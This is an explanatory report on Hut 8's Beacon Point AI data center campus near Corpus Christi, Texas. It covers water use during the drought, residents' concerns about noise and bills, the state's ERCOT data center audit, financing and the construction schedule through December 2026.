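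The city eased its restrictions soon afterward, moving to Stage 2 on 4 August after 596 days in Stage 3, according to *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions, moves to Stage 2* (Rackley, 2026). It moved to Stage 1 later that month. Stage 1 allows customers to run sprinklers once a week, in the morning or evening, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *City Manager Peter Zanoni Declares Stage 1 Water Restrictions*. The rules apply to industrial and wholesale customers as well as households, and the city's *Stage 1 FAQ* (2026) lists fines of up to $500 a day.

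The shortage has not ended. In August, state regulators let the city keep reservoir water that it would normally release to protect the bay and estuary (Clow, 2026, *TCEQ approves emergency order to pause reservoir water releases*). On 26 October, Lake Corpus Christi was 80% full, but the much larger Choke Canyon was only 21.2% full, according to the city's water department (Corpus Christi Water, 2026). Their combined level was 37.6%. The combined level had reached 40.2% by 30 November, when Stage 1 drought restrictions were still in force (Benitez, 2026, *Local water supply hits 40.2% capacity as Stage 1 drought restrictions remain*). The city can lift the last restrictions only after the level has stayed above 50% for 15 days in a row.

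Rackley reported that the city is also investing $1 billion in its water supply. The City of Corpus Christi said in August that its plans include groundwater, water reuse and desalination. But the forecast moved by 21 months between early June and late July, and it could move again. Hut 8 expects to open the first hall of Phase 2 in the second quarter of 2028, only a few months before the emergency date in the July forecast.

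### Beacon Point's share of the region's water

The region drew an average of 95.08 million gallons a day from its rivers, reservoirs, pipelines and wells in June and 107.25 million in July, according to the City of Corpus Christi (2026). The table compares the July figure with Hut 8's estimates and the illustrations above, for both phases together.

| Water use, both phases | Gallons a day | Share of July's regional use |
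|---|---|---|
| Restrooms and sinks, from Hut 8's estimate | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| Cooling fill, if 3.6 million gallons last four years | about 2,500 | 0.002% |
| Cooling entirely by evaporation, which Hut 8 has ruled out | about 6.6 million | 6% |
| Gas plants supplying all the electricity, hypothetical | about 4 million | Not comparable, since the plants could be anywhere in ERCOT |

By Hut 8's figures, the campus would use 20,000 gallons of water a day, or about one gallon in every 5,400 that the region uses. That would supply about 75 homes at the city's residential baseline of 8,000 gallons a month. Large industrial and other high-volume users bought about 60 million gallons a day in 2024, according to KRIS 6 News, which is about 3,000 times what the campus would use.

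The estimate of 10,000 gallons a day for restrooms and sinks looks high. With 115 permanent workers in each phase, it comes to 87 gallons per worker, several times normal office use. The tenant's staff and visiting contractors could account for part of the difference, or Hut 8 may have left a generous margin. Miller described the figure as a ceiling, "less than 10,000 gallons a day".

Dry cooling protects Hut 8's business as well as the reservoirs. A campus that relied on city water for cooling could lose a quarter of its supply in a Level 1 emergency and might have to slow its computers. If one phase normally evaporated 3.3 million gallons a day and kept doing so despite the 25% cut, the surcharge would be only about $3,300 a day, while rent on the first phase averages about $1.8 million a day over the 15-year lease. But the city has ruled out enforcement against households that exceed their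 allocation, not against businesses, so a business could face more than a surcharge. With a sealed cooling system, the cut would apply only to the restrooms and sinks.

Hut 8 therefore has a good reason to keep its promise, but it is less clear who could hold the company to it. KRIS 6 News reported in June that the site needed no city or county approval, which removes one common way for local governments to set conditions. Officials had more leverage in Batavia, Illinois, where Hut 8 planned a $500 million data center with closed-loop cooling. They considered a contract that would limit the site to 1,000 gallons a day, according to Shaw Local's *$500M Batavia data center could be limited to 1K gallons of water* (2025). Shaw Local (2025) also reported that a critic told officials the draft only implied closed-loop cooling and trucked-in water and should explicitly require both. Hut 8 has promised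 both for Beacon Point on its website and in interviews.

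## Residents, electricity bills and the state's grid audit, June to December 2026

Calallen residents began objecting to Beacon Point on local television in June 2026. KRIS 6 News interviewed two of them, Troy Sample and Tricia Munoz, and reported that some neighbors live "just feet from the proposed property". Sample, who has lived in Calallen for more than 30 years and says he can't move, was worried about noise, water and the power grid. Munoz, who works from home, had left another community partly to get away from its data centers, and she expected Beacon Point to bring more of them to Calallen. Hut 8 told the station that it would find its own water, work with electric providers to limit the effect on the grid and make little noise. Neither resident believed the company, and Munoz said that unless a promise is "in writing, it doesn't happen".

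On 24 August, Hut 8 presented its plans to the board of the Calallen school district. One speaker didn't mind living near the campus but objected to having it near a grade school. Another spoke of noise causing migraines and headaches up to three miles away. No data hall was running at Beacon Point, so this speaker probably meant another site or the construction work, but KRIS 6 News did not say which. Hut 8's representatives said the company was studying how the building's design could reduce noise, had prepaid its electricity costs and was sourcing its own water.

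The Coastal Watch Association, an environmental group formed in nearby Ingleside, also raised concerns about light pollution and wastewater. Guajardo's *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott's audit* reports that the group's outreach manager, Hector Gonzales, flew over the site in July. He thinks Hut 8 chose the closest open farmland to water and electricity. The site is across from the Lon C. Hill power station and near an AEP Texas substation, which makes a short grid connection plausible. It is also near the O.N. Stevens Water Treatment Plant, where Gonzales expects the wastewater to go. That plant makes drinking water and doesn't treat sewage, so he seems to have the wrong plant. It is still unclear where Hut 8 will send its used coolant.

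| Objection | Hut 8's reply | Evidence that would test the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hum | Design for "minimal noise disruption", with more measures if needed | Noise study and a decibel limit at the nearest homes |
| Closeness to homes and a school | None reported | Site plan showing distances |
| Strain on the grid | Homes and hospitals get power first in an emergency; backup generation on site | ERCOT's studies and approval |
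| Higher electricity bills | Hut 8 has paid in advance for the infrastructure it needs | Payment terms agreed with AEP Texas |
| Water and wastewater | Sealed cooling system filled from outside the county | Contracts for supply and disposal |
| Light at night | None reported | Lighting plan |
| More data centers to follow | None reported | Hut 8's plans for other land nearby |

The reply on emergencies partly describes the cut-off that Senate Bill 6 already requires. Homes can still lose power in a severe shortage, because cutting off the campus reduces demand only by the amount the campus was drawing.

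### Noise and distance

Most of the everyday noise will come from the cooling fans, which run day and night. Diesel generators are loud too, but they normally run only for tests and outages.

Hut 8 does not appear to have published its noise study. In June, Hut 8 said on its project page that it was working with outside firms to study noise. After the August meeting, the district's superintendent, Scot Hafley, told residents they could find the presentation on the Hut 8 or Beacon Point website. Neither the June page nor the report of the meeting gives a decibel limit or the distance from the fans to the nearest home. Jacobs wrote a preliminary noise assessment for the Florida project, so residents could reasonably ask for a similar one.

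Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 more decibels means ten times the sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. In open air, noise from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, though noise from a long bank of fans fades more slowly at close range. As a hypothetical example, if one phase produced 60 decibels at 100 meters, the level would be about 48 at a house 400 meters away. A second phase, equally loud and equally far from the house, would raise this to about 51.

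The site may not leave much room for a buffer. If its 525 acres formed a square, it would be about 0.9 miles across. If the two phases took up 442 acres, as NVIDIA's example design suggests, the remaining land would form a strip only about 60 meters wide around them. Hut 8 could still place the fans well inside each phase's area or on the side away from the houses.

State law offers residents little protection from noise. Under the disorderly conduct statute, as Texas Scorecard describes it, noise is "unreasonable" if it exceeds 85 decibels after the person making it has received notice. To reach 85 decibels at the house in the example, the campus would have to emit about 5,000 times the sound power of its first phase alone.

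Neighbors of a bitcoin mine in Hood County, near Fort Worth, have tested this law. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that residents measured noise just under 85 decibels, while a county-funded study found about 60 decibels close to the mine and 35 to 53 in neighborhoods. According to Texas Scorecard, a constable took his own measurements and concluded that the mine was breaking the law. The mine's owner, MARA Holdings, extended a 24-foot soundproofing wall and replaced 67% of the fans with liquid cooling, but residents told the Tribune that this had done little.

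The comparison with Beacon Point is imperfect because the mine used far more small fans close to its computers. But at the noise levels in the county's study, the mine could be well within the state threshold and still make its neighbors miserable. A promise to obey the law would therefore do little to protect residents in Calallen unless Hut 8 also accepted a lower limit in writing.

### Why the county cannot simply refuse

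Hut 8 needs no city or county approval for the project because the site is just outside Robstown's city limits, KRIS 6 News reported on 8 June. A Texas city can keep industry away from houses inside its limits, but a county has only the powers that the state constitution or legislature gives it, and most counties have no general power to zone land. Nueces County could make Hut 8 follow narrower rules, such as those on floodplains, septic systems and the division of land into lots, but it couldn't reject the campus just for being in a field beside houses.

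Hood County commissioners tried to go further by proposing a temporary halt on large data centers while they studied the effects, but the proposal failed 3–2, according to CBS News' *Hood County moratorium on AI, crypto facilities fails in 3–2 vote*. A moratorium might not have survived a lawsuit, because state law has a procedure for cities to impose one on development but no equivalent for counties. Some of the bitcoin mine's neighbors tried to form a city, which could have regulated noise.

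A county has more influence over a developer that wants a tax abatement, a temporary property tax cut granted by contract, because the county can include conditions on noise or setbacks. Hut 8 declined to tell KRIS 6 News whether it had requested or received an abatement, although a summary at the end of the same report lists "none requested or received". County Judge Connie Scott, the county's chief elected official, said the county could not have granted one because its abatement policy was out of date. Her statement covers the county up to June, but not other taxing bodies or later months.

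Without zoning or an abatement contract, the county has no obvious way to give Munoz the written commitment she wants. Residents could sue for nuisance once the campus is running, but such lawsuits are slow and expensive. Hut 8 could also sign a voluntary agreement with the county or the school district, but none of the three KRIS 6 News reports from June and August mentions one.

### What "pre-funded" covers

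Hut 8 says on its project page that it does not expect the campus to raise residential bills, mainly because the company "has pre-funded all necessary infrastructure costs required to serve its load". The "prepaid" electricity costs mentioned in the report on the school board meeting are probably a looser wording of the same claim. Paying for years of electricity in advance would be a different and much more expensive commitment.

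The claim is easiest to believe for the campus's own substation, which is part of what Hut 8's $4.25 billion bond pays for. It is harder to check for equipment that AEP Texas will own, because Hut 8's page gives no amount and doesn't list the upgrades. "Pre-funded" could also describe two arrangements. If Hut 8 makes a contribution in aid of construction, it pays for a line outright and other customers don't pay for it. If Hut 8 only posts security, AEP Texas can keep the money when the project fails but returns it as the campus starts to use its power. After that return, the cost of the line goes into the rates that all customers pay.

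Texas shares those costs across almost the entire ERCOT grid. The PUC approves how much each utility may recover each year for owning and running its high-voltage lines, and adds the amounts together. It divides the total among the companies that distribute power, based on their customers' demand during the grid's busiest 15 minutes in each month from June through September. This method is called four coincident peak, or 4CP. Large customers generally pay according to their own demand in those four intervals, while households pay through a charge on each kilowatt-hour.

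Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the lines cost $6 billion a year and other customers draw an average of 80,000 MW at the four peaks. If Beacon Point drew its full 1,000 MW each time, it would pay 1/81 of the total, or $74 million a year, and other customers' combined share would fall by the same amount. Those customers would save money only if new lines for the campus added less than $74 million to the annual total. If owning a line costs about 10% of its construction price each year, they would break even at roughly $740 million of construction not paid for by Hut 8.

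If the campus cut its demand to 200 MW during the four peaks, its bill would fall to about $15 million, and other customers would pay the remaining $59 million. Bitcoin miners in Texas have long used this tactic. An AI tenant would find it harder, but batteries, generators or a short pause in training would all work. Cutting demand at the peaks also helps the grid, so some discount is fair. But cutting demand for an hour a year can erase most of the charge for lines that the campus uses all year, which is why Senate Bill 6 ordered the PUC to review the charging method.

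Because customers across the whole grid share the cost, a new transmission line near Corpus Christi would raise bills in Dallas about as much as in Calallen. One campus would have little effect on any household's bill, but the state is concerned about the combined effect of hundreds.

Pre-funding also doesn't affect the price of electricity itself. Beacon Point would use at most 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, very roughly 2% of the electricity on ERCOT's grid. Wholesale prices rise if demand grows faster than supply, and households on fixed-rate plans would face the increase when they renew.

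### The studies Hut 8 cites

Hut 8 also relies on research from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Charles River Associates. According to Hut 8's summary, the studies found "no clear evidence" that data centers directly cause higher residential rates. The company adds that fuel, distribution costs, weather and state policy affect rates more, and that large customers can help spread a utility's fixed costs.

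The last point is sound, and the 4CP example shows how it works. In its best-known work on the subject, from 2025, Lawrence Berkeley compared electricity prices across US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that they tended to rise less where demand grew faster. But much of that growth used spare capacity on existing lines and power plants. A state average can also hide a transfer from households to businesses, and the period ended before campuses the size of Beacon Point were common.

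Past averages can't show how a 1,000 MW customer will affect electricity bills on a grid with far more requests than it can serve. Estimating that would require the cost of AEP Texas's upgrades, the amount Hut 8 has paid and the campus's likely demand at the four peaks. On the evidence available, Hut 8's forecast of no increase is plausible for the campus alone, but the company hasn't documented enough to support its promise that "none of these costs" will reach households.

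### The governor's demands in June and August

On 10 June, two days after Hut 8 gave its assurances to KRIS 6 News, Governor Greg Abbott told the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). He also told it to begin reducing households' transmission costs by 31 July and, with ERCOT, to propose further protections by 17 July. He promised to seek laws on efficient cooling, reporting of water and electricity use, setbacks and noise.

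By late July, Abbott was treating some of those plans for future laws as standards projects should already meet. After the developer Diode withdrew its data center project in Henderson County, the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026) listed closed-loop cooling, setbacks from neighborhoods and noise reduction among the June expectations. Abbott also expected projects to lower residential bills and add to the state's generating capacity.

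Beacon Point's sealed cooling system is what Abbott asked for. Hut 8 expects the project not to raise electricity bills, which falls short of the reduction the governor wants. Backup generators and batteries could help in a shortage, but they do little to meet the demand for new capacity, and Hut 8 doesn't mention a power plant on the project page. Setbacks and noise are the hardest of these expectations to judge because Hut 8 has published so little about them.

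The PUC and ERCOT's reply, released on 24 July, covered both completed work and plans. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026), data centers would have to pay for transmission built to serve them and contribute toward lower household bills. New data centers would have to cut their demand quickly when ERCOT told them to. The agencies asked the legislature to clarify their power to set reliability requirements, which suggests some doubt about how far they could go under existing law.

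On 3 August, Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center moving through ERCOT's connection process. ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said that no data center could move forward until the audit was complete and that ERCOT must refuse to connect any that failed to comply. Each project had to disclose:

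- tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects
- annual and peak electricity use, and any generation of its own
- annual and peak water use, the source of the water and the type of cooling
- measures to protect neighbors, such as noise control, lighting and setbacks
- who owns and controls it

The questions cover most of what Calallen residents had asked. A state agency with power over the grid connection would now ask them, which the county had no means to do.

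### How the audit works

The same day, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), ERCOT postponed the classification of projects in Batch Zero, its first joint study of large connection requests. The classification had been due on 7 August. ERCOT also stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) told the PUC on 20 August that this pause would last until it had verified which projects were eligible for the batch. By its count, 17 projects with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW had completed every step except approval to energize.

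Despite the pause, the PUC allowed ERCOT to keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that the PUC also approved the deadline changes. ERCOT presented the following timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 31 August 2026 | Conditional classification of projects in Batch Zero |
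| August and September | First requests for evidence |
| October and November | More requests, and time for developers to explain or fix problems |
| 10 December | ERCOT files two reports with the PUC |
| 17 December | PUC meeting |
| 9 April 2027 | Batch Zero study results due |

The April date looks doubtful. ERCOT said in August that it did not yet know how the delay would affect the study. WilmerHale's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks for Data Center Developers*, the law firm's advice to clients, states that ERCOT does not expect to meet the April date.

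One of the December reports will cover eligibility. Batch Zero divides projects into "base loads", which are far enough along for ERCOT to count them in the grid's expected demand, and "studied loads", which must wait for the study to show how much power they can have. Depending on how its project qualifies, a developer may have to show that it controls the land, has a customer, has ordered equipment with long lead times and has signed contracts for the building and substation. For some projects, the utility must also confirm that the developer has paid its contribution toward construction. ERCOT may inspect sites due to receive power before 1 April 2027.

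The first group has about 300 projects, 90% of them data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT will remove any that fail the check or don't respond. One technical requirement is a computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. ERCOT had already reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable on the first attempt. Developers had 24 days to correct the rest.

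The other report, the Community Impact Review, will cover the governor's questions about water, noise, public money and ownership. It includes projects as small as 25 MW, and ERCOT plans to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026). Under ERCOT's plan, projects that fail the eligibility check will be removed, but the community review has no similar pass mark, such as a maximum noise level. Developers that don't comply with Abbott's order could be denied connection, but they could comply just by answering the questions, even if residents disliked the answers.

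### Hut 8's response and Beacon Point's position

Hut 8 (2026) welcomed the audit in a statement on 10 August, affirming its "commitment to responsible data center development". Guajardo reported that chief executive Asher Genoot said the directive was consistent with how the company already worked. Hut 8 also said the campus's design included batteries to reduce voltage problems, one of ERCOT's main concerns about data centers, but Guajardo's report does not give the batteries' size.

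The statement included praise from Hafley, Nueces County Sheriff J.C. Hooper and Mark Escamilla, the president of Del Mar College. Hafley's praise came two weeks before his school board heard residents' objections. Escamilla spoke about jobs and training in fields such as electrical systems. Their praise shows that Hut 8 has support in local institutions, but none of the three can vouch for the grid connection or the noise.

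As of 5 December 2026, neither ERCOT nor the PUC had announced whether Beacon Point had passed the audit. The reports were due on 10 December, and ERCOT's August presentation named no projects. In July, before the audit, Hut 8 said initial energization was on schedule for the first quarter of 2027. It repeated that date on 4 August, the day after Abbott's order, but the summary line of its November results doesn't include an energization date.

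Before a large load can receive power, ERCOT must include it in a quarterly study of the grid's stability. ERCOT expected the August study to cover six large loads, totaling about 1,959 MW, that were due to receive power in the first quarter of 2027. Beacon Point would need to be one of the six to stay on schedule, unless it had already passed an earlier study. If it is one of them, the 700 MW that Genoot expects in that quarter would be 36% of the total.

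That study included only projects with at least conditional status as a base load. If ERCOT instead treats Beacon Point as a studied load, the campus must wait for results due in April 2027 or later, and Hut 8 will miss its date. ERCOT could also split the project, treating the first 700 MW as a base load and the remaining 300 MW as a studied load. That would fit Genoot's remark in August about the "package" Hut 8 had submitted to the batch process.

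Hut 8 probably has a stronger case than most developers because it has a signed tenant, a construction contract with Jacobs, an agreement with AEP Texas and a substation under construction. If ERCOT lifts the pause after the PUC meeting on 17 December, about 15 weeks will remain before the end of March, so the audit need not delay the campus. But a dispute over the evidence or a problem with the computer model could easily use up that time.

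Passing the audit would not protect the campus from later changes in the law. Megally, LeDoux and Ohlenforst (2026), in *Texas Takes Aim at Data Centers*, expect the 2027 legislature to consider setbacks, noise rules and an end to the sales tax exemption for data centers. The state projects that the exemption will cost it $3.3 billion in 2028 and 2029. The state sales tax is 6.25%, so if $5 billion of a phase's estimated $8.5 billion cost went on qualifying equipment, the exemption would save about $310 million in tax. WilmerHale warns that a federal order of 26 August restricting some foreign-made grid equipment could affect equipment already in use.

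Residents may learn less from the audit than Hut 8 does. ERCOT plans a confidential version of the community report identifying projects that failed to respond, and it has not promised to publish each developer's answers. People in Calallen could therefore still have only the company's assurances about noise and setbacks, even if the state receives Beacon Point's figures.

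## The second phase and construction progress, July to December 2026

Hut 8 leased the second half of Beacon Point on 20 July 2026, 75 days after the first. The same unnamed tenant signed a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease for another 352 MW of IT capacity, on what Hut 8 called "substantially the same terms". The second building will use the 500 MW of utility capacity that the first does not use, so Hut 8 needs no more power from AEP Texas for it.

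All 1,000 MW is now committed to one customer, although Hut 8 had planned for several. Hut 8's project page refers to "the first two phases", which suggests more might follow, but a third would need a larger grid agreement. The two leases made up $19.6 billion, or 74%, of the $26.6 billion in AI leases Hut 8 had signed by July, so the company depends heavily on this tenant.

Genoot called the tenant's decision to double its space "the strongest validation an asset can receive". The decision is good evidence that the tenant wants the site and its power, but weaker evidence of Hut 8's ability to build, because the company had built very little there by July.

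### What Hut 8 has built so far

Hut 8 moved 500 MW of Beacon Point into its "construction" category in May, when it announced the first lease. But in June, KRIS 6 News found no firm start date for the work. The May change probably reflected the signed lease more than any work on the site.

By July, Hut 8 had reported that site preparation was underway and that it had procured "long-lead critical equipment". Site preparation usually means clearing and leveling the ground, digging drainage and laying temporary roads. The equipment may not have arrived yet, since a large transformer, for example, can take years to be delivered.

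Hut 8 reported in its August results that work had begun on the Phase 1 building and the substation. *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection* (Verma and Mohanty, 2 September 2026) described both of the company's AI campuses as under construction, but it is a financial forecast, not an account of a site visit.

| Date in 2026 | Reported status | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 500 MW moved to "construction" | A signed customer |
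| June | No firm start date, according to KRIS 6 News | Major work had probably not begun |
| 20 July | Site preparation underway, long-lead equipment bought | Early groundwork |
| 4 August | Phase 1 and substation construction begun | Work on permanent structures, extent unknown |
| 4 November | Contracted projects advancing "toward delivery" | Progress in general, with no detail about Beacon Point |

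On the August results call, Genoot said delivery was something investors could "verify in real time". He then gave dated milestones for the steel and concrete at River Bend. On Beacon Point, he discussed the new lease but gave no construction milestones. The image Hut 8 published with the July lease was a "preliminary rendering".

Genoot said on Hut 8's August call that, for the first building on each campus, the company had contracts for all the equipment with long lead times and had fixed prices with its general contractor and subcontractors. This supports the view that Jacobs and its subcontractors carry much of the risk of rising costs in Phase 1. He did not say what they would owe if they finished late.

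Hut 8's accounts give a rough check on construction progress. The company raised $7.5 billion in bonds for River Bend and Beacon Point's first phase between April and June. At the end of June it still held about $6.8 billion in restricted cash, mostly from those bonds, so it had spent only around $700 million on the two projects, including fees. As an illustration, if building Phase 1 takes $3.6 billion of its $4.25 billion bond, spent evenly from July 2026 to the end of 2027, Hut 8 would spend $200 million a month. The actual rate may differ, but construction on schedule should use hundreds of millions of dollars each quarter. A small drop in restricted cash would suggest a delay if Hut 8 had raised no new project money.

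### Funding and cost per megawatt

Hut 8 closed the $4.25 billion bond sale on 9 June. The sale covers half of the company's $8.5 billion estimate for each phase, which includes computing equipment. *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, Louisiana Economic Development's announcement of the River Bend campus, similarly gives an investment of up to $10 billion for the first phase there, only part of which is Hut 8's own spending.

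| Amount | Total | Per MW of IT capacity | Per MW of utility capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point Phase 1 bond | $4.25 billion | $12.1 million | $8.5 million |
| River Bend bond | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million | $9.8 million |
| Beacon Point, each phase with computing | $8.5 billion | $24.1 million | $17 million |
| River Bend Phase 1 with computing | up to $10 billion | $40.8 million | $30.3 million |

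The bonds measure building costs imperfectly because they also cover fees and reserves and exclude Hut 8's own contribution. Still, Beacon Point's bond is about 9% smaller per megawatt of computing, which fits Genoot's claim that the second building Hut 8 contracted was cheaper than the first. He expects the third, Beacon Point's Phase 2, to be cheaper again. Part of the Phase 2 saving may come from the substation, which the Phase 1 bond pays for, rather than from better construction.

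The $8.5 billion figure looks low for a fully equipped phase. Subtracting the bond leaves $4.25 billion for computing equipment, or about $2.5 million for each of the 1,728 racks the building might hold. Racks from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation commonly cost about $3 million, and newer ones are likely to cost more. River Bend's estimate leaves about $28 million per megawatt for equipment, compared with $12 million at Beacon Point. At River Bend's rate, one Beacon Point phase would cost about $14 billion in total. Hut 8 may have counted only some of the tenant's equipment, or used an old estimate.

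In August, the second phase was the only one of Hut 8's three AI projects under construction that lacked full financing. When an analyst asked how the company would pay its own share, Genoot replied that Hut 8 could afford it using the same kind of bond as before, but was considering other structures and would give details "in the coming weeks".

His first point is plausible, but Hut 8 would have little unrestricted cash left. River Bend's bond covered about 95% of that project's cost. If a $4.25 billion bond covered the same share of Phase 2, Hut 8 would have to supply about $224 million. It had $233.6 million in unrestricted cash at the end of June. Genoot also said that Hut 8 regards its bitcoin as much like cash and would sell some to fund projects if the time was right.

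In the summary line of its November results, Hut 8 wrote that it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money it can use without issuing new shares. This could be financing for Phase 2 or a company-wide credit line, but Hut 8 did not specify which in the summary.

Phase 1 has more financial protection against a delay. Its bond covers the planned construction up front, so Hut 8 does not have to return to lenders halfway through. Hut 8 also negotiated four years before principal repayments start, compared with two at River Bend. If the four years run from the June 2026 sale, repayments would begin almost three years after the first data hall is due. A delay of a few months would cost Hut 8 rent while it still owed interest, but should not make it miss a principal repayment.

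### Construction and permanent jobs

Hut 8 estimates that each phase will create about 945 construction jobs and 115 permanent ones, for a campus total of about 1,900 and 230. Fewer than 1,900 people could work on construction, because electricians and pipefitters who finish the first building may move to the second. The project page does not make clear whether 945 is the peak number of workers or the total over the phase.

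At River Bend, Hut 8's Louisiana campus, Louisiana Economic Development expects about 1,000 workers at the peak of construction and at least 75 permanent jobs. This is 0.31 permanent jobs per megawatt of IT capacity, close to the 0.33 Hut 8 estimates for Beacon Point. The Louisiana agency also estimates 193 indirect jobs, such as those at local suppliers. Hut 8 gives no indirect figure on the Beacon Point page.

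At $8.5 billion a phase, the investment comes to about $74 million per permanent job. Construction labor is a small part of the cost. If 945 people worked for 15 months at an illustrative $100,000 a year, they would earn about $118 million, less than 3% of the Phase 1 bond. Much of the rest is for equipment that factories elsewhere will make.

### River Bend as a test of the schedule

In May, Genoot told investors on Hut 8's results call that Beacon Point follows "the same structure we established with River Bend". River Bend is due to open a quarter earlier, so it is the best available test of whether Hut 8 and its construction partners can finish on time.

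Its record so far is mixed. In November 2025, before the campus had a tenant, Genoot said a 300 MW facility there was on track to operate in late 2026. When Hut 8 announced the lease in December, it moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 and gave the capacity as 330 MW. The lease may explain the change, since a tenant often wants a different design. The new date held for more than eight months, and Verma and Mohanty still gave it in September.

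By early August, crews at River Bend had been putting up the building's steel for about two months and the substation's for a few weeks. They were starting to pour the concrete floors, and Hut 8 expected to finish the building's foundations that month. Genoot said the tenant would receive the data halls one at a time "across 2027", so the second-quarter date applies only to the first hall. Hut 8 seems to plan the same staged delivery at Beacon Point.

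Beacon Point's schedule looks tight compared with River Bend's. Construction at River Bend, in Louisiana, was underway by mid-December 2025, at least 15 to 18 months before its first hall is due. Beacon Point was still at the site preparation stage in mid-July 2026, about 11 to 14 months before its own first hall is due. If it took as long as River Bend, the hall would be finished between late October 2027 and late January 2028, one or two quarters late. Hut 8 may save some of that time by reusing designs, and early work at River Bend may have been slow because the lease was not yet final.

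The steelwork allows a more exact comparison with River Bend, where the first hall is due 10 to 13 months after steel started to go up. At the same pace, steel would have to start going up at Beacon Point by the end of November 2026 for the first hall to be ready by the end of September 2027. A dated photograph of the site would show whether the steelwork had started by then.

The two campuses may also share a customer. On the August call, Genoot said Hut 8 was building River Bend for Anthropic, even though the direct tenant is Fluidstack. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to use computing capacity at Beacon Point through the cloud company Lambda. If both accounts are right, Anthropic will see how well Hut 8 delivers in Louisiana before it receives any space in Texas.

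### The December lease and the partner model

On 1 December, Hut 8 (2026) announced its first in-house AI data center build-out, for a different lease. The tenant is an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. The 18-year lease is worth $7.2 billion and covers about 200 MW of utility capacity that is already energized. According to secwatch.observer, a Hut 8 affiliate will "self-perform" the construction and aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027.

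TMTPost's *Hut 8股价盘前一度大涨约11%，签下72亿美元AI算力租赁长约*, a brief report from a Chinese technology news site, links the choice to Hut 8's record of quickly building sites for ASICs, the specialized chips used in bitcoin mining. That experience with power equipment is relevant, but AI halls need far more complex cooling and testing.

The lease should bring in an average of $400 million a year, or $2 million per megawatt of utility capacity, compared with $1.31 million at Beacon Point. Some of the difference comes from three more years of rent increases, but the first-year rent is still about 46% higher per megawatt. Tenants evidently will pay more for power they can use within months, although this one may also be paying more because its credit is weaker. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a trade article, covers this deal and several others.

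In July, Hut 8 planned to use its Beacon Point partners for Phase 2 as well, and it had already fixed its contractors' prices for Phase 1, so the new project does not show that it has given up on them there. The project does weaken the argument that outside partners are essential to how the company builds. Hut 8 seems to see partners as the right choice for large new campuses and its own team as quicker for a smaller site that already has power.

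Building in-house saves Hut 8 a general contractor's profit margin and a long contract negotiation. It also leaves no outside contractor to absorb cost overruns or pay for delays, since any penalty an affiliate paid would be the group's own money. The affiliate could still get fixed prices from its subcontractors.

Timing is the more immediate concern for Beacon Point. The December project and River Bend's first hall are both due in the second quarter of 2027, when Beacon Point's crews should be testing equipment for a hall due in the third quarter. Jacobs and Vertiv can provide many of the specialists at Beacon Point, but Hut 8's managers will have to oversee all three projects at once.

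secwatch.observer also reports that the new lease raised the value of Hut 8's AI leases, before renewals, to $35.4 billion. Without the new $7.2 billion, that leaves $28.2 billion, or $1.6 billion more than in July, with no increase in utility capacity at the older sites. Hut 8 may have extended one of the earlier leases or changed how it counts them.

### From energization to a working data hall

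Hut 8 lists energizing and commissioning as part of the construction stage on its project page, followed by delivery to the tenant. At a liquid-cooled site, the work between first power and the first computing job normally runs as follows.

1. Once ERCOT approves, AEP Texas supplies power to the substation. Engineers check the meters and protective equipment, then usually leave the transformers running without a load for a day or so in case a fault appears.
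2. Crews energize the site's cables, switchgear and smaller transformers one section at a time, so that they can quickly find any fault.
3. They flush dirt and metal particles out of the cooling pipes, fill the system and start the pumps, fans and chillers. They can do some of this before grid power arrives, using temporary generators.
4. Crews test each system separately and then all of them together. With no computers in the hall yet, they use load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and warm the coolant as racks would. They also cut power and stop pumps on purpose to check that the backup systems respond.
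5. Hut 8 hands over the hall. The tenant will normally want to see the test results before accepting it.
6. The tenant installs its racks, connects them to the power, coolant and network, and runs trial jobs to find faulty parts.

Hut 8 is targeting the third quarter of 2027 for the fifth step. Installation alone would take the tenant 29 working days at ten racks a day, if a hall holds 288 racks, one sixth of the 1,728 estimated for the building. The first AI work at Beacon Point might therefore not begin until the fourth quarter, even if Hut 8 delivers on time.

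Crews can test the second hall while the tenant fills the first, and the later halls should go faster if they have the same design. But a fault in the substation or the main switchgear could delay several halls at once.

### Delays that would move the 2027 and 2028 dates

| Cause of delay | First Phase 1 hall, Q3 2027 | First Phase 2 hall, Q2 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid approval or utility work | Moves once the spare time runs out | Moves only if the delay is very long |
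| Steel, concrete or equipment for Phase 1 | Moves if it holds up testing | Moves if Phase 2 needs the same crews |
| Problems in commissioning | Moves | Could move if the design needs changes |
| Phase 2 funding or construction contract | No effect | Moves |
| Last 300 MW of grid power | No effect | Affects later halls, not the first |

Late grid power is the most visible risk because ERCOT was still auditing data centers in early December. Assuming the first hall takes four months to test after energization, Hut 8 could receive power as late as the end of May 2027, two months after the end of its target quarter, and still deliver by the end of September. Receiving power any later would probably delay delivery, because a 59 MW hall is too large to test fully on a few temporary generators.

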